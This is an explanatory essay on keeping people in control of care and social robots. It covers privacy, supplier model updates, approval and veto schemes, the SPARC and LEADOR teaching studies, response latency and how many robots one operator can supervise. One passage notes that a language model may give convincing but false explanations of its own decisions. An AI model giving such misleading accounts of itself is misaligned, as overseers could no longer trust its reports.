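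The recordings can do harm even if nobody steals them. Andriella and colleagues argue that the distinctive danger of personalisation is what a robot can infer by combining data. A late breakfast, a refused walk and a short phone call reveal little separately, but over several months they might indicate that Abe is depressed. He may have agreed to the recording without realising that anyone could infer this from it. The robot can also reveal private information through its behaviour, for instance by reminding him about his medicine in front of a visitor. And because it moves around the house, it may collect data about relatives and guests who never agreed to be recorded.

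European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to use it only for stated purposes. This is hard to reconcile with keeping everything in case an investigator wants it. The same difficulty arises in Andriella and colleagues' example of a robot that gives cognitive training to older people. Users can have their past records deleted on request, but the developers keep interaction logs for auditing. The example does not cover what happens when a user asks to delete a record that an auditor needs.

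Designers can reduce the conflict by deciding which facts they need to keep. To correct the reminder hour, Bob only needs to know how often he and his father each said yes at each hour. Robin could store those totals, delete the audio after a few days, and still let Bob remove his own answers. But the developers would have to realise beforehand that it mattered who answered. Raw recordings are valuable to investigators because they may contain facts that the developers didn't think to count.

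Users also need to know when the robot is recording and what it has concluded about them. Andriella and colleagues recommend signals during the interaction, rather than relying on a consent form that somebody signed months ago. They also recommend controls that people can adjust for different situations. Abe might accept a microphone in the kitchen but not in the bedroom.

Telling people about monitoring can change what they are willing to say. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide to values in human–robot interaction, notes that openness may make a robot less effective if it is meant to encourage personal disclosure. It also reports that sharing information can sometimes improve the support a child receives, but may damage the confidentiality the child expects. A child who knows a robot reports to the teacher may stop confiding in it. Hiding the reports would deceive the child into talking,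 so it is better to design a robot that passes on less.

### When the supplier changes the model

A robot may use a large language model that another company supplies and runs on that company's computers. The company could then replace or adjust the model remotely. Robin might answer Abe differently the next morning, even though its own program and stored counts, and perhaps every file that Bob or an auditor could inspect in the house, had stayed the same.

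As with learning, a test on the day of delivery no longer covers the robot's behaviour after this change. But nothing in Abe's house caused it. Someone reading his interaction log could see that Robin's answers had changed, but not why. The change could also reach every house at once, whereas the mistake about the reminders stayed in house B.

Andriella and colleagues note that responsibility for harm is harder to assign when the AI systems in one robot come from different providers. The robot's maker may be unable to answer Dignum and colleagues' questions about training data because only the supplier knows the answers. The ethical black box would not solve this problem by itself, since its optional version number is for the robot and it has no separate field for the version of a model running elsewhere.

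The robot's explanations cannot replace these records, because a language model's account of its decision can be convincing but false, as Mazzola and colleagues warn. If Abe asked Robin why it had become less talkative, a new model might generate a considerate reason when the real cause was the supplier's update.

Neither work measures how often suppliers make such changes or how the changes affect people at home. Robin's maker could still prepare for them by logging the exact model version with each reply, asking the supplier for notice of changes, and repeating its safety tests before accepting a new version. It would also need the right to keep the old version for a while if the new one failed. Without that right, the maker might learn exactly what was wrong with Robin but be able to correct it only by switching off its conversation.

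## Why keep people in the loop, and how is it done?

If a supplier's update makes Robin curt with Abe, good records will let an engineer find the cause the following week, but to help Abe that evening, somebody has to be able to notice the change and step in.

A person must be able to find out and change what an autonomous robot is doing, for two reasons. The robot chooses its actions to suit its circumstances and, if it learns, its past experience, so nobody fixes them in advance. It also can't bear responsibility for what it does. Dignum and colleagues accept both points.

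This conclusion does not quite follow, because a company could leave Robin alone with Abe and satisfy the demand that somebody answer for any damage by paying for it. Ruling this out also requires Matthias's principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Even then, a designer might have had enough control months earlier to be held responsible fairly. The better reason for involving someone at runtime is that an overseer may be able to stop Abe from swallowing the wrong tablet, whereas compensation comes only afterwards.

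The stronger form of the conclusion is that a more autonomous robot needs more human involvement. This is consistent with operational autonomy, which is the absence of an operator, if "involvement" means what an overseer is able to do rather than how busy anyone is. An operator who hands Abe a tablet by remote control knows which tablet he picked. If Robin picks it, Bob has less to do, but he needs some way to find out what Robin picked and why. The need for oversight also depends on how much harm is possible. A robot that chooses Abe's music by itself probably doesn't need an overseer, but a simple pill dispenser may need one because somebody could fill it wrongly.

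### Other ways to make the decision

Dignum lists four ways to handle a machine's moral decisions. Besides human control, they are regulation, moral reasoning by the machine and random choice.

Regulation means arranging the surroundings so that the machine never faces a moral dilemma. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. For Robin, it might be a locked dispenser that releases only the prescribed tablet at the prescribed time. Even if Robin reasoned badly while Bob was asleep, Abe could not get a double dose from the dispenser. This is more reliable than supervision, but only against dangers that somebody listed beforehand. Nobody can arrange a living room so that Robin never makes a hurtful remark. A person also still has to reset the dispenser when the doctor changes the prescription.

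A machine with moral reasoning would evaluate the consequences of its options and explain its choice in moral terms, so it could act when Bob was out of reach. But Dignum points out that ethical theories give different answers to the same dilemma. If Abe asks Robin to keep quiet about a missed tablet, a robot that judges actions by their results might tell Bob, while one that follows a rule of confidentiality would not. Somebody has to choose between the theories, just as somebody has to rank Robin's values. Even good moral reasoning wouldn't help if Robin's camera had misread the label.

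Random choice suits cases where every option seems wrong, or where the options are equally good. It could fairly decide which of two care-home residents picks the television channel. Dignum suggests that it approximates human behaviour, citing evidence that people under time pressure tend to choose justice and fairness over careful reasoning. But a preference for fairness isn't random. Choosing at random also wouldn't help a robot detect an error, such as a tablet in the wrong compartment.

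A company might instead involve people thoroughly while designing Robin, then leave it to run, but experts can't always describe in advance what they would do. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) draws on earlier research in which therapists discussed how robots might help with rehabilitation. The therapists' responses depended so much on the client and the moment that the researchers struggled to extract clear rules. Designers can still set firm limits, such as a maximum dose or speed, but within those limits a robot that has to respond like a good therapist will meet situations that no one discussed during design.

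### Five ways to supervise a robot

Suppose Robin is about to give Abe his midday tablet. Bob could supervise it in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | What Bob sees | What he can change | If he does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action Robin proposes | He can accept, reject or replace it | Abe gets no tablet |
| Period for veto | The proposal and the time left | He can cancel or replace it before the time runs out | Robin hands over the tablet |
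| Request for help | Robin's question and its reason for stopping | He can make the decision that Robin can't | Robin waits or follows a fallback plan |
| Monitoring with a stop control | Robin's actions as they happen | He can halt the robot | Robin carries on |
| Later review | A record of what Robin did | He can change its settings or its jobs from then on | Robin keeps its present behaviour |

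Researchers already use approval with robots that generate speech. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of 86 studies of robots and virtual agents with large language models, describes an experimenter who approves each reply before the robot speaks. It also describes a system that draws the robot's plan on a screen so that users can check it before the robot moves. Approving a whole plan takes fewer decisions than approving each step, but the person agrees before knowing how the early steps will turn out. For example, Bob might approve "give tablet after lunch" and not learn that Abe had not eaten his lunch.

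Bob also needs enough information to judge a proposal. Seeing a photograph of the tablet beside the care plan entry would give him a chance to spot a mistake.

During a veto period, the robot treats Bob's silence as consent. That is reasonable for a song, which Bob can stop after a few bars, but risky for a tablet, which he can't take back. It also leaves the record unclear, because Bob may have agreed to the proposal or never seen it. An "accept" button would let an investigator tell the difference, provided Bob sometimes used it.

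Stopping a robot has to leave it in a safe position. If Bob stops Robin while it is holding out a cup of hot tea, its hand should stay closed. A stop control lets Bob end an action but not improve it. Some systems give the person finer control, including one described in the review that lets users tell a robot in ordinary language what to do differently while it works.

Later review is the only arrangement in which Bob sees many decisions together. Reading a month of answers, he might notice the mistake about Abe's exercise reminders, which he couldn't spot from any single message. But nothing forces Bob to open the log, and if he never does, Robin effectively runs without oversight.

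Designers can mix the arrangements in one robot. Robin might need approval for a new medicine, allow a veto on a new exercise time, and play songs without asking anyone.

### Handing over a decision

Dignum and colleagues say that a robot must detect when it can't continue and tell its user why. They add that designers must provide for shared awareness, so that people understand the situation by the time they have to intervene.

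If Robin sends Bob the message "I need help with the midday tablet", Bob will have to ring his father to find out what is wrong. It would be more useful for Robin to report that the compartment holds two white tablets although the plan lists one, that Abe has eaten, that Robin has given him nothing yet, and that the dose is due by two o'clock. Robin could then ask whether to give one tablet or wait while Bob rings the pharmacy. Bob could decide within a minute, without having to work out what happened in the last half hour.

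A robot can refer a problem to a person only if it detects the problem. Suppose Robin's software estimates how sure it is of each tablet's identity, and asks Bob whenever it is less than 90% sure. In 1,000 handovers, it might misidentify five tablets, ask about three of those, and also ask about 40 tablets that it had identified correctly. Raising the limit to 99% might catch a fourth mistake but lead to 200 needless questions. Abe would still get the fifth misidentified tablet, because the software was almost certain about it. These figures are invented, but with any such limit, catching more mistakes means asking more needless questions. Social mistakes are even harder for a robot to detect. If Abe falls silent because Robin has mentioned his late wife, Robin may have no sign that it should ask for help. The 2026 review reports that robots with language models still need human oversight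 because they miss such implicit cues.

The user may also be the wrong person to ask. Abe may not be able to tell one white tablet from another. Bob or a pharmacist would be better to ask, and Robin needs a plan for when neither answers, such as keeping the tablet and calling a nurse. A careful designer would treat the decision as unassigned until somebody accepts it.

### Teaching a robot while supervising it

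Approving every action gives people a lot of control but takes a lot of work. Emmanuel Senft and his colleagues designed a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), in which the robot learns from the person's corrections, so the work should shrink. They first tried it in simulation, and with a second robot standing in for a person. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test with children.

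The robot starts with no rule for choosing its actions. At first a person, whom Senft and colleagues call the teacher, selects all its actions, as the hidden operator does in a Wizard of Oz experiment. The robot begins learning from these selections at once and uses what it learns to propose actions. The teacher can accept a proposal, cancel it or replace it with another action. If she does nothing, the robot carries out its proposal after a short delay. The robot also learns from her responses, and as its proposals improve she should have less to correct.

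In the school study, the program described each moment with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, such as an animal's energy in the game or how recently the child had touched the screen. When the teacher chose an action, she marked on her tablet which features of the situation had mattered. The program stored the action and the values of those features with a reward of 1. When she refused a proposal, it stored a reward of −1. Twice a second, the program compared the current moment with its stored examples, found the closest example for each action, and used it to estimate that action's reward. It then decided whether to propose the most promising action.

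Suppose the teacher moves a mouse towards some wheat as a hint, and marks the mouse's energy and its distance from the wheat. The next time the mouse is hungry and the wheat is near, the program can propose the same hint, wherever the other animals are. Because it ignores the numbers she did not mark, it can learn from far fewer examples than if it compared all 210 numbers.

SPARC also had a safeguard that did not depend on the teacher. The robot could choose only from 655 actions that the researchers had prepared, all of which involved moving animals, pointing things out, encouraging or congratulating the child, or reminding them of the rules. At worst, a proposal would have been badly timed or unhelpful. In Dignum's terms, the researchers combined human control with a restricted setting.

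### The study in two schools

The study involved 75 children aged eight to ten at two primary schools in Plymouth. Each child sat opposite a small humanoid robot called NAO, with a large touchscreen between them, and played a game about food webs. The child had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to plants or other animals they could eat. The game had four rounds, and the child took a knowledge test before the first, after the second and after the last.

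Each child met one of three versions of the robot, with 25 children in each group. The passive robot gave instructions at the start but no help during the game. The supervised robot learned from a psychology PhD student, who chose its actions and responded to its proposals without knowing the researchers' hypotheses. The autonomous robot then used what the supervised robot had learned. The researchers replaced the PhD student's tablet with software that accepted every proposal after a short delay. They picked children at random for each session but had to finish the supervised sessions before starting the autonomous ones.

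The robot's help made no measurable difference to what the children learned. Senft and colleagues calculated how much of the knowledge a child lacked at the start the child had gained by the end:

gain = (final score − first score) / (highest possible score − first score)

A child whose score rose from 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 is a perfect score, would have a gain of 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The statistical analysis favoured no difference between the groups by a factor of nearly seven.

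Children discovered more of the correct pairs of animal and food with either active robot, supervised or autonomous, than with the passive one, and the two active robots did not differ. They kept the animals alive longer with the supervised robot than with the passive one. They also did so with the autonomous robot, but that difference was inconclusive. In his thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, Senft (2018) put the improvement over the passive robot at 10 to 30%, depending on the measure.

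The autonomous robot copied the teacher's timing well. For each type of action, it waited about as long as the supervised robot did after the child fed an animal. It copied less well how often she used each type of action, with clear differences in four of the five types that the researchers compared. *LEADOR* later described the frequencies as similar, which does not match the original analysis.

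Senft and colleagues also concede that they don't know whether the robot's learning was necessary. They compared the learned behaviour only with no help, so a robot that followed hand-written rules, or even offered hints at random, might have done just as well.

### The teacher's workload

The need for correction did not fall over the 25 supervised sessions. The numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant. She was still busy near the end of the training. In the log for the 23rd child, the robot made eight proposals in the first minute of play. The teacher accepted two, replaced two with hints of her own and told the robot to wait on the other four. In one case, she stopped the robot from congratulating the child, then chose the same action herself a second and a half later, after the child had fed another animal.

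In her diary, though, she reported that the work became easier and that she sometimes had time to type notes during a session. She wrote that she largely ignored the robot's proposals at first, then considered them without much confidence. From about the 12th session she let more of them through, though she never trusted the robot completely. Practice with the controls could account for some of this, so the diary is weak evidence that the robot's learning saved her any effort.

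The main problem, according to Senft and colleagues, was that the robot proposed actions too often for the teacher to judge each one properly. In the third session she wrote that she was cancelling everything "to avoid inappropriate suggestions" and dismissing more than she wanted to. This may have damaged the training as well. The program treated a refusal as evidence that the action was wrong, so when she cancelled a good proposal because she was too busy to consider it, she taught the robot to avoid a useful action. A "not now" button that stored no reward would have let her dismiss a proposal without marking it as wrong. Senft and colleagues suggest giving teachers control over the learning process too, which could include how often the robot makes proposals.

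The teacher may have rejected more of the robot's ideas than necessary. She was still rejecting many at the end, yet when the researchers let the robot act on all of its ideas, the next 25 children did about as well. Late in the study she admitted that she tended to block proposals "even when they are valid". But bad advice may also have had too little effect on children's performance in the game to be noticed, since even the passive robot's pupils learned as much as the others. The study therefore doesn't show when a school could safely remove the teacher. For ethical reasons, she and another adult stayed in the room throughout, even with the autonomous robot.

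### Experts as designers and teachers

LEADOR, which stands for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, extends this kind of teaching to the whole development of a robot. Winkle and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. Researchers study the place where the robot will work and define the problem with the people there.
2. Together they choose the robot and plan its interactions, including what part the expert will play once it is in use.
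3. They decide what the robot can sense and do, and design the controls for teaching it.
4. Engineers build the robot's software and the teaching system.
5. The expert teaches the robot during real sessions with the people it is meant to help.

In ordinary participatory design, experts advise at the beginning and engineers then program the behaviour. In LEADOR, engineers build a way to teach the robot, and the expert uses it to teach much of the behaviour. The expert can judge from the robot's proposals when it is ready to work alone, and can return to teaching later.

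The method grew out of two studies. The food-web experiment contributed the teaching step but not the participatory design, because the researchers designed the game and the robot's actions without involving schoolteachers. The other study, *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020), combined all five steps. A fitness instructor helped to design, teach and evaluate a robot coach at a university gym.

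The coach was a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. It led ten people through a 27-session programme from Britain's National Health Service that trains beginners to run five kilometres. Before the programme began, the instructor spent about 12 and a half hours in design sessions, choosing what the robot should take into account and supplying everything it said. He then used SPARC to teach it during 151 of the 232 exercise sessions. In another 32, the robot acted on what it had learned, while the instructor was still present but let every proposal through. In the remaining 49, it followed rules based on his advice, for comparison.

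The learned behaviour was better than the rules, a comparison the school study lacked. It also varied between runners, because the instructor had treated them differently. When the runs became harder, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. The researchers added an extra walk, and he taught the robot to support it, although it had no earlier examples.

At the gym, the instructor and the robot also came to share the work in a way nobody had planned. Late in the programme, the instructor began to spend more time stretching with each runner, so he let the robot start warming up the next one. A participant said it was reassuring to follow Pepper's instructions knowing the instructor was there if anything went wrong.

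The evidence is limited because the same instructor helped design the robot, taught it and judged the result. Winkle and colleagues think his part in the design probably gave him a sense of ownership, and he described the robot as more of a colleague than a tool. He may therefore have judged it leniently. He too was still rejecting many proposals at the end of the teaching phase, yet he approved of the robot's behaviour when he let it act autonomously. Winkle and colleagues leave open whether the experts would have considered the rejected actions wrong on seeing them afterwards, and whether the proposals influenced the experts' own choices. One way to test the first question would be to show the instructor recordings of accepted and rejected actions some weeks later, without telling him which he had rejected.

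### Supervision and the purpose of therapy

Keeping an expert in control doesn't ensure that the expert uses the robot for a good purpose. DREAM, a European research project that helped fund the school study, used NAO robots in therapy for autistic children. Two of Senft's co-authors, Baxter and Belpaeme, also worked with Pablo Esteban and others on how to build a supervised autonomous system for such therapy. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) cites that research.

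Critics of DREAM object that it was not open about what the therapy was for. The robots delivered a form of applied behaviour analysis, which trains behaviour through repetition and reward. A child would sit in front of the robot and repeat what it said. In the critics' view, the project never examined the aim of this training, so the element of control over the child stayed hidden. They also object to presenting a programmable machine as if it were a person, because families may then expect it to understand more than it does. In DREAM's survey, 85% of respondents agreed that using social robots in healthcare was ethically acceptable, but the critics consider the question too vague to show support for using them in this therapy.

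The critics rely on argument rather than measurements, and they claim only that the robots may make children more anxious. Many therapists would also dispute their description of the method. But the point about transparency holds whether or not the therapy works. Even when a therapist can cancel everything the robot does, the child's parents may not know what the sessions are meant to change. The critics would let the child decide whether to interact with the robot, which would require a way for the child to end the session, separate from the therapist's stop button.

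A related problem is that people may not know how much a human is controlling the robot. At the Plymouth schools, the teacher sat out of the children's sight and pretended to take no interest while she chose the robot's actions. In the gym, the runners knew that the instructor was supervising, but the researchers deliberately left it unclear how much he controlled the robot. This secrecy helps researchers compare a supervised robot with an autonomous one, but in ordinary use it would leave people unsure whether to complain to the robot's supplier or to its supervisor.

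### Supervising robots that use language models

Advance approval is more valuable but harder to provide when a robot uses a language model. Senft's robot had 655 possible actions, and a head teacher could have read them all before the robot met a child. Nobody can read all of a language model's possible replies in advance, so an overseer who wants to prevent a bad one has to read each reply after the model writes it and before the robot says it.

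According to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, some researchers use Wizard of Oz set-ups, in which a hidden person controls the robot, to cope with unreliable models. Some use semi-autonomous robots to limit inappropriate replies, breakdowns in conversation and physical danger. In other projects, people select or edit what the model has written. In the review's account, full autonomy is one design choice among several, and the right level depends on the task and the setting. In one of the reviewed studies, by Hsu and colleagues, control of a robot for people with dementia passed over three years from a hidden person to a GPT model.

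Other designers restrict the task, the way Dignum's regulation restricts a machine's surroundings. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes TalBot, a talking robot head that uses ChatGPT to help young children with language difficulties. The researchers tested and refined it with 13 children aged five and a half to six and a half, and interviewed seven educators and trainees. They designed the game so that children did not need to reveal personal information, and if a child changed the subject, the model steered the conversation back to the game. This restriction is weaker than a locked dispenser because it relies on the model to stay on topic.

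A third possibility is to put an adult between the model and the child. *Our Coding Adventure* (2025) uses language models to create stories for Cubetto, a simple programming robot for preschoolers that does not converse. The method is meant to support teachers' own creativity, and the children receive nothing directly from the model. A teacher can therefore think a story over and reject it the evening before the lesson. *Our Coding Adventure* argues that, under this arrangement, it makes little sense for the model's developers to protect children by blocking its answers, since deciding what is appropriate isn't their job. That argument depends on the teacher reading the story first, so it would not apply to a robot like Robin, whose replies reach Abe within seconds.

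## What does supervision cost in speed and attention?

An overseer who has to approve Robin's next sentence must do so before Abe loses patience. If she also watches other robots, she may be busy with one of them when Abe speaks.

### The pace of conversation

People answer each other quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), by Stivers and colleagues, used video recordings of everyday talk in ten languages to measure the gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer, and found much the same pattern of timing in all of them. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469.

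Other studies give both shorter and longer gaps. *Human turn-taking development* cites a comparison of 24 languages in which the gap averaged 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, though differences in method rule out a direct comparison with the ten languages.

A speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to plan a single word, according to *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*. To answer within 200 milliseconds, people must therefore start planning while the other person is still talking. A robot that waits for silence before it starts work can't answer as quickly.

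People seem to give robots longer to answer. Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How Quickly Should a Communication Robot Respond?*, tested delays of up to three seconds and found that people liked a robot best when it answered after one second. They also tested conversational fillers, which a robot uses to signal that it is about to answer, as a person might say "let me see". People preferred the fillers to silence, according to TechRadar's *Mumbling robots more pleasing than the silent type*.

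A filler makes a wait more bearable without shortening it. It also commits the robot to saying something. If Robin says "let me see" and the overseer then rejects its answer, Robin needs another one at once because Abe has already waited for the first.

How people interpret a pause depends on what they asked. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) explains that people often take a short pause as a sign that a system is working. If the pause is long, they assume the system is thinking when the question was hard, or that something is wrong when they expected a quick answer. Abe might wait patiently while Robin plans a week of meals, but wonder whether it had broken down if it took as long to tell him what day it is.

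### A budget of seconds

Many robots that use language models are slow even when nobody checks their replies. Recent versions of Pepper, the humanoid that coached runners at the university gym, took between 3.84 and 8.96 seconds to respond. Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026), in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot*, collected these figures from earlier work and put the acceptable limit at one to two seconds. They attribute the slowness to the usual chain of three programs, each of which adds a delay. The first turns speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third turns the reply into speech.

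Suppose Robin has a faster version of this chain. The figures are invented for illustration. Robin takes 0.5 seconds to decide that Abe has finished speaking, 0.3 to recognise his words, 0.8 to compose a reply and 0.3 to begin saying it. Abe waits 1.9 seconds, which is just about acceptable. If a person has to approve the reply first and takes three seconds, Abe waits 4.9 seconds.

According to *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), a response begins to feel unnatural after two seconds, and a silence of more than four can disrupt the conversation. Approval would therefore make a slightly slow robot seem to have stopped listening. Three seconds is also optimistic, since it assumes that the overseer is already looking at the screen and that the reply is short. A longer reply would be delayed further if the overseer wanted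 to read all of it, because Robin would have to finish writing it before speaking. Without approval, Robin could start speaking the first sentence while it composed the rest.

Studerus and colleagues replace the chain with a single model that takes in and produces sound. They call their system low-latency but give no measured delay, and they concede that developers have less control over the exact wording. The older chain produces a written reply before the robot speaks, which is the natural point for a person to check it, so a faster design can make advance approval harder. On their version of Pepper, the user can interrupt the robot by tapping its screen, but only after hearing the start of the reply.

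### Avoiding the wait

An overseer can avoid most of the delay by making her decision at another time. With the same illustrative figures, the main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Abe's wait for a reply | What the overseer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every reply | 4.9 s | Very little, if she has time to read |
| Approving kinds of reply in advance | 1.9 s | Control over the wording and the moment |
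| Approving a plan for the conversation | 1.9 s, after a longer wait at the start | The chance to reconsider after each step |
| One-second period for veto | 2.9 s | Most of the time she needs to read and decide |

In a conversation with 20 replies, approving them one by one would add a minute of silence. The overseer would only have to approve a plan once, which might take 15 seconds, and she could do it before Abe sat down.

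Approving kinds of reply in advance means making the decision even earlier. Bob might allow Robin to talk about football and read out reminders from the care plan, but not to give medical advice. *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, 2013) describes a related practice called offline teleoperation, in which a therapist or teacher programs a robot between sessions with behaviour that will probably be useful in the next one. Nobody has to wait for the therapist during the session, but she has to guess what the child will do, just as Bob has to guess what might come up in a chat about football. If Abe mentions that he used to watch matches with his late wife, Robin's reply falls within an approved topic, but no one has approved it for that moment.

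A veto period saves less time than it seems to, because Robin has to wait until it ends unless the overseer accepts early. A three-second period brings Abe's wait back to 4.9 seconds. A veto works better when the action can wait. If a tablet isn't due for half an hour, Robin can give Bob ten minutes to object without delaying the tablet.

A company could also have Robin ask for approval only when its software recognised a reply as risky. If one reply in 20 needed checking, the average wait would rise by 0.15 seconds, but Abe would still wait 4.9 seconds for that reply. The reply would probably concern something that mattered to him, such as a pain in his chest, so Robin should tell him that it is asking someone.

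### How many robots can one person handle?

Supervision also takes up somebody's day. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define this neglect time as the expected time before the performance of an ignored robot drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person then needs, on average, to bring the robot back to its best performance. Together they give an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, known as fan-out:

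number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run for 60 seconds without help and then needs 15 seconds of attention, its supervisor has time to help four others while it runs alone, so she can handle five in total. If both times are 10 seconds, she can help only one other before the first needs her again, so she can handle two.

Even one such robot is a burden for somebody with other work. A robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds would interrupt Bob 48 times an hour and take up 12 minutes of his time. He would have the other 48 minutes to himself, in one-minute stretches.

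With five robots, the person has no spare time. She helps each in turn for 15 seconds and finishes with the fifth after 75 seconds, just as the first needs her again. If the third robot takes 25 seconds instead of 15, the fourth, the fifth and then the first each wait ten seconds. She can't catch up unless a later robot needs less help than usual.

People don't ask for help on a timetable, so clashes are normal. Suppose the averages stay at 60 and 15 seconds but both times vary at random, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the person helps robots in the order in which they need her. A standard queueing calculation gives these results:

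| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before she starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 3 s |
| 3 | 55% | 7 s |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s |

A person supervising five robots is idle a fifth of the time because requests arrive unevenly. Yet a robot that needs help waits 19 seconds on average, and so does whoever is talking to it. Even with two robots, the average wait is three seconds, not counting the time the supervisor takes to read the request and decide what to do.

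This may explain why *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reached a more generous conclusion about team size. Its mathematical analysis, checked by simulation, showed that the largest useful team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. In the example above, a sixth robot would get more work done by using some of the person's idle time, but it would raise the average wait to 27 seconds. The simulated robots were surveying an area, where waiting only delays the work, whereas a robot that stops talking for 27 seconds has probably lost its listener.

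### What the estimate leaves out

Neglect time depends on the standard the robot has to meet. If Robin only has to keep talking, an operator could ignore it for hours. If it has to understand what Abe says, its neglect time may end the first time it mishears him. A company can therefore give each operator more robots without improving them, by accepting worse conversations.

How a person directs a robot also affects how well it performs when she attends to something else. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, interrupting them with sums or a second robot. After 30 seconds without attention, robots following a list of places to visit still performed at about 40% of their capacity. The performance of robots that students steered by joystick or directed one junction at a time had fallen to nearly zero. In a smaller test with a real robot, directing it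 junction by junction gave better results while the person was paying attention, but performance fell faster afterwards. Social robots probably involve a similar trade-off. An operator who supplies every sentence may produce a better conversation than a script would, but a scripted robot keeps talking when the operator turns to somebody else.

Fan-out also assumes that a person notices at once when a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue for adding the time a robot spends waiting, either because the person is busy or because she hasn't noticed the problem:

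number of robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect time, 15 of interaction time and 15 of waiting, the estimate falls from five robots to three.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones with one of four levels of computer support. In the busier sessions, counting the time drones spent waiting for the person reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of support. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting time in those sessions, far more than queues did.

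One version of the support highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. A screen full of helpful suggestions might distract Robin's overseer in the same way.

Only three people used each kind of support, and the simulation ran several times faster than real missions, so the percentages won't transfer to care homes. The pattern probably will, since an overseer can't respond to a conversation she doesn't know has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing example, four robots keep the overseer busy for almost that much of the time.

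A person's trust in the robot also affects her workload. Olsen and Goodrich observe that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common models overestimated how many robots a person could handle. If Robin can manage alone for 60 seconds and each check takes 15, an operator who waits the full 60 seconds can handle five such robots, but a nervous operator who checks after 20 can handle only two. Reassuring her would raise that number, but is justified only if Robin really can manage for 60 seconds.

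### One operator, several conversations

Supervising several social robots is particularly difficult because an operator can't follow four conversations at once the way she can glance at four maps. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008) describes a system that let one operator control up to four robots as they talked to people, operating one while monitoring the others. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009) extended the idea to four robots that moved around as well as talked. In *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2012) identify listening to several conversations as a challenge that earlier work on search and navigation robots had not addressed. The number of robots these systems allowed doesn't indicate how well each user fared.

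A later trial did count how often the operator reached people in time. For *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024) set up two booths near the exit of an aquarium in Osaka, each with two small robots that autonomously asked visitors what they had enjoyed. One operator watched both booths by video. When she was ready, she took over one of the robots, recommended a souvenir in a disguised voice, and handed the conversation back to the software.

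On the days when an operator was working, visitors completed 366 conversations, and she took part in 286. Her job was hardest when both booths had visitors. She finished a recommendation in one booth while the other was occupied 194 times, and she got to the other booth in time in 148 of those cases (76%). Network trouble caused some of the failures. In others, she couldn't start the next recommendation soon enough, and the robots made it without her.

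The fan-out estimate would have been too high here. A conversation lasted about 359 seconds on average, and the operator needed about 81 seconds from requesting control to giving it back. That leaves 278 seconds in which the robots could run without her, so the estimate is 278/81 + 1, or about four booths. With only two, she missed almost a quarter of the overlapping conversations. She had to step in after the robots' questions and before a time limit, so her free time in the rest of the conversation didn't help.

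Sakai and colleagues had the robots talk to each other while the operator caught up. After she asked to take over, one robot would turn to the other, say that the visitor liked white tigers, for example, and ask it to suggest something suitable. This sounded like a natural exchange to the visitor and gave the operator a summary that led into her first sentence. She needed the summary because, in the busiest hour, she once had only nine seconds between ending one recommendation and requesting the next.

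Visitors were keener to buy the souvenir when the operator recommended it, and more willing to recommend the robots to a friend. According to the paper's abstract, they were also more satisfied, but their answers to the satisfaction questions did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison may also favour the operator, because conversations she had difficulty managing could switch to the autonomous condition.

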